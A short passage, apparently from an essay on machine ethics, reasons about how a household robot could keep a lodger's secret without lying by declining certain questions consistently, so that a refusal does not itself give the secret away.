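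Most people would expect a discreet housekeeper to keep the secret without lying. A robot could follow the same rule until the owner asked directly whether the lodger was leaving. If it declined to answer only when there was a secret, its refusal would reveal the secret, so it would have to decline such questions even when it had nothing to hide.
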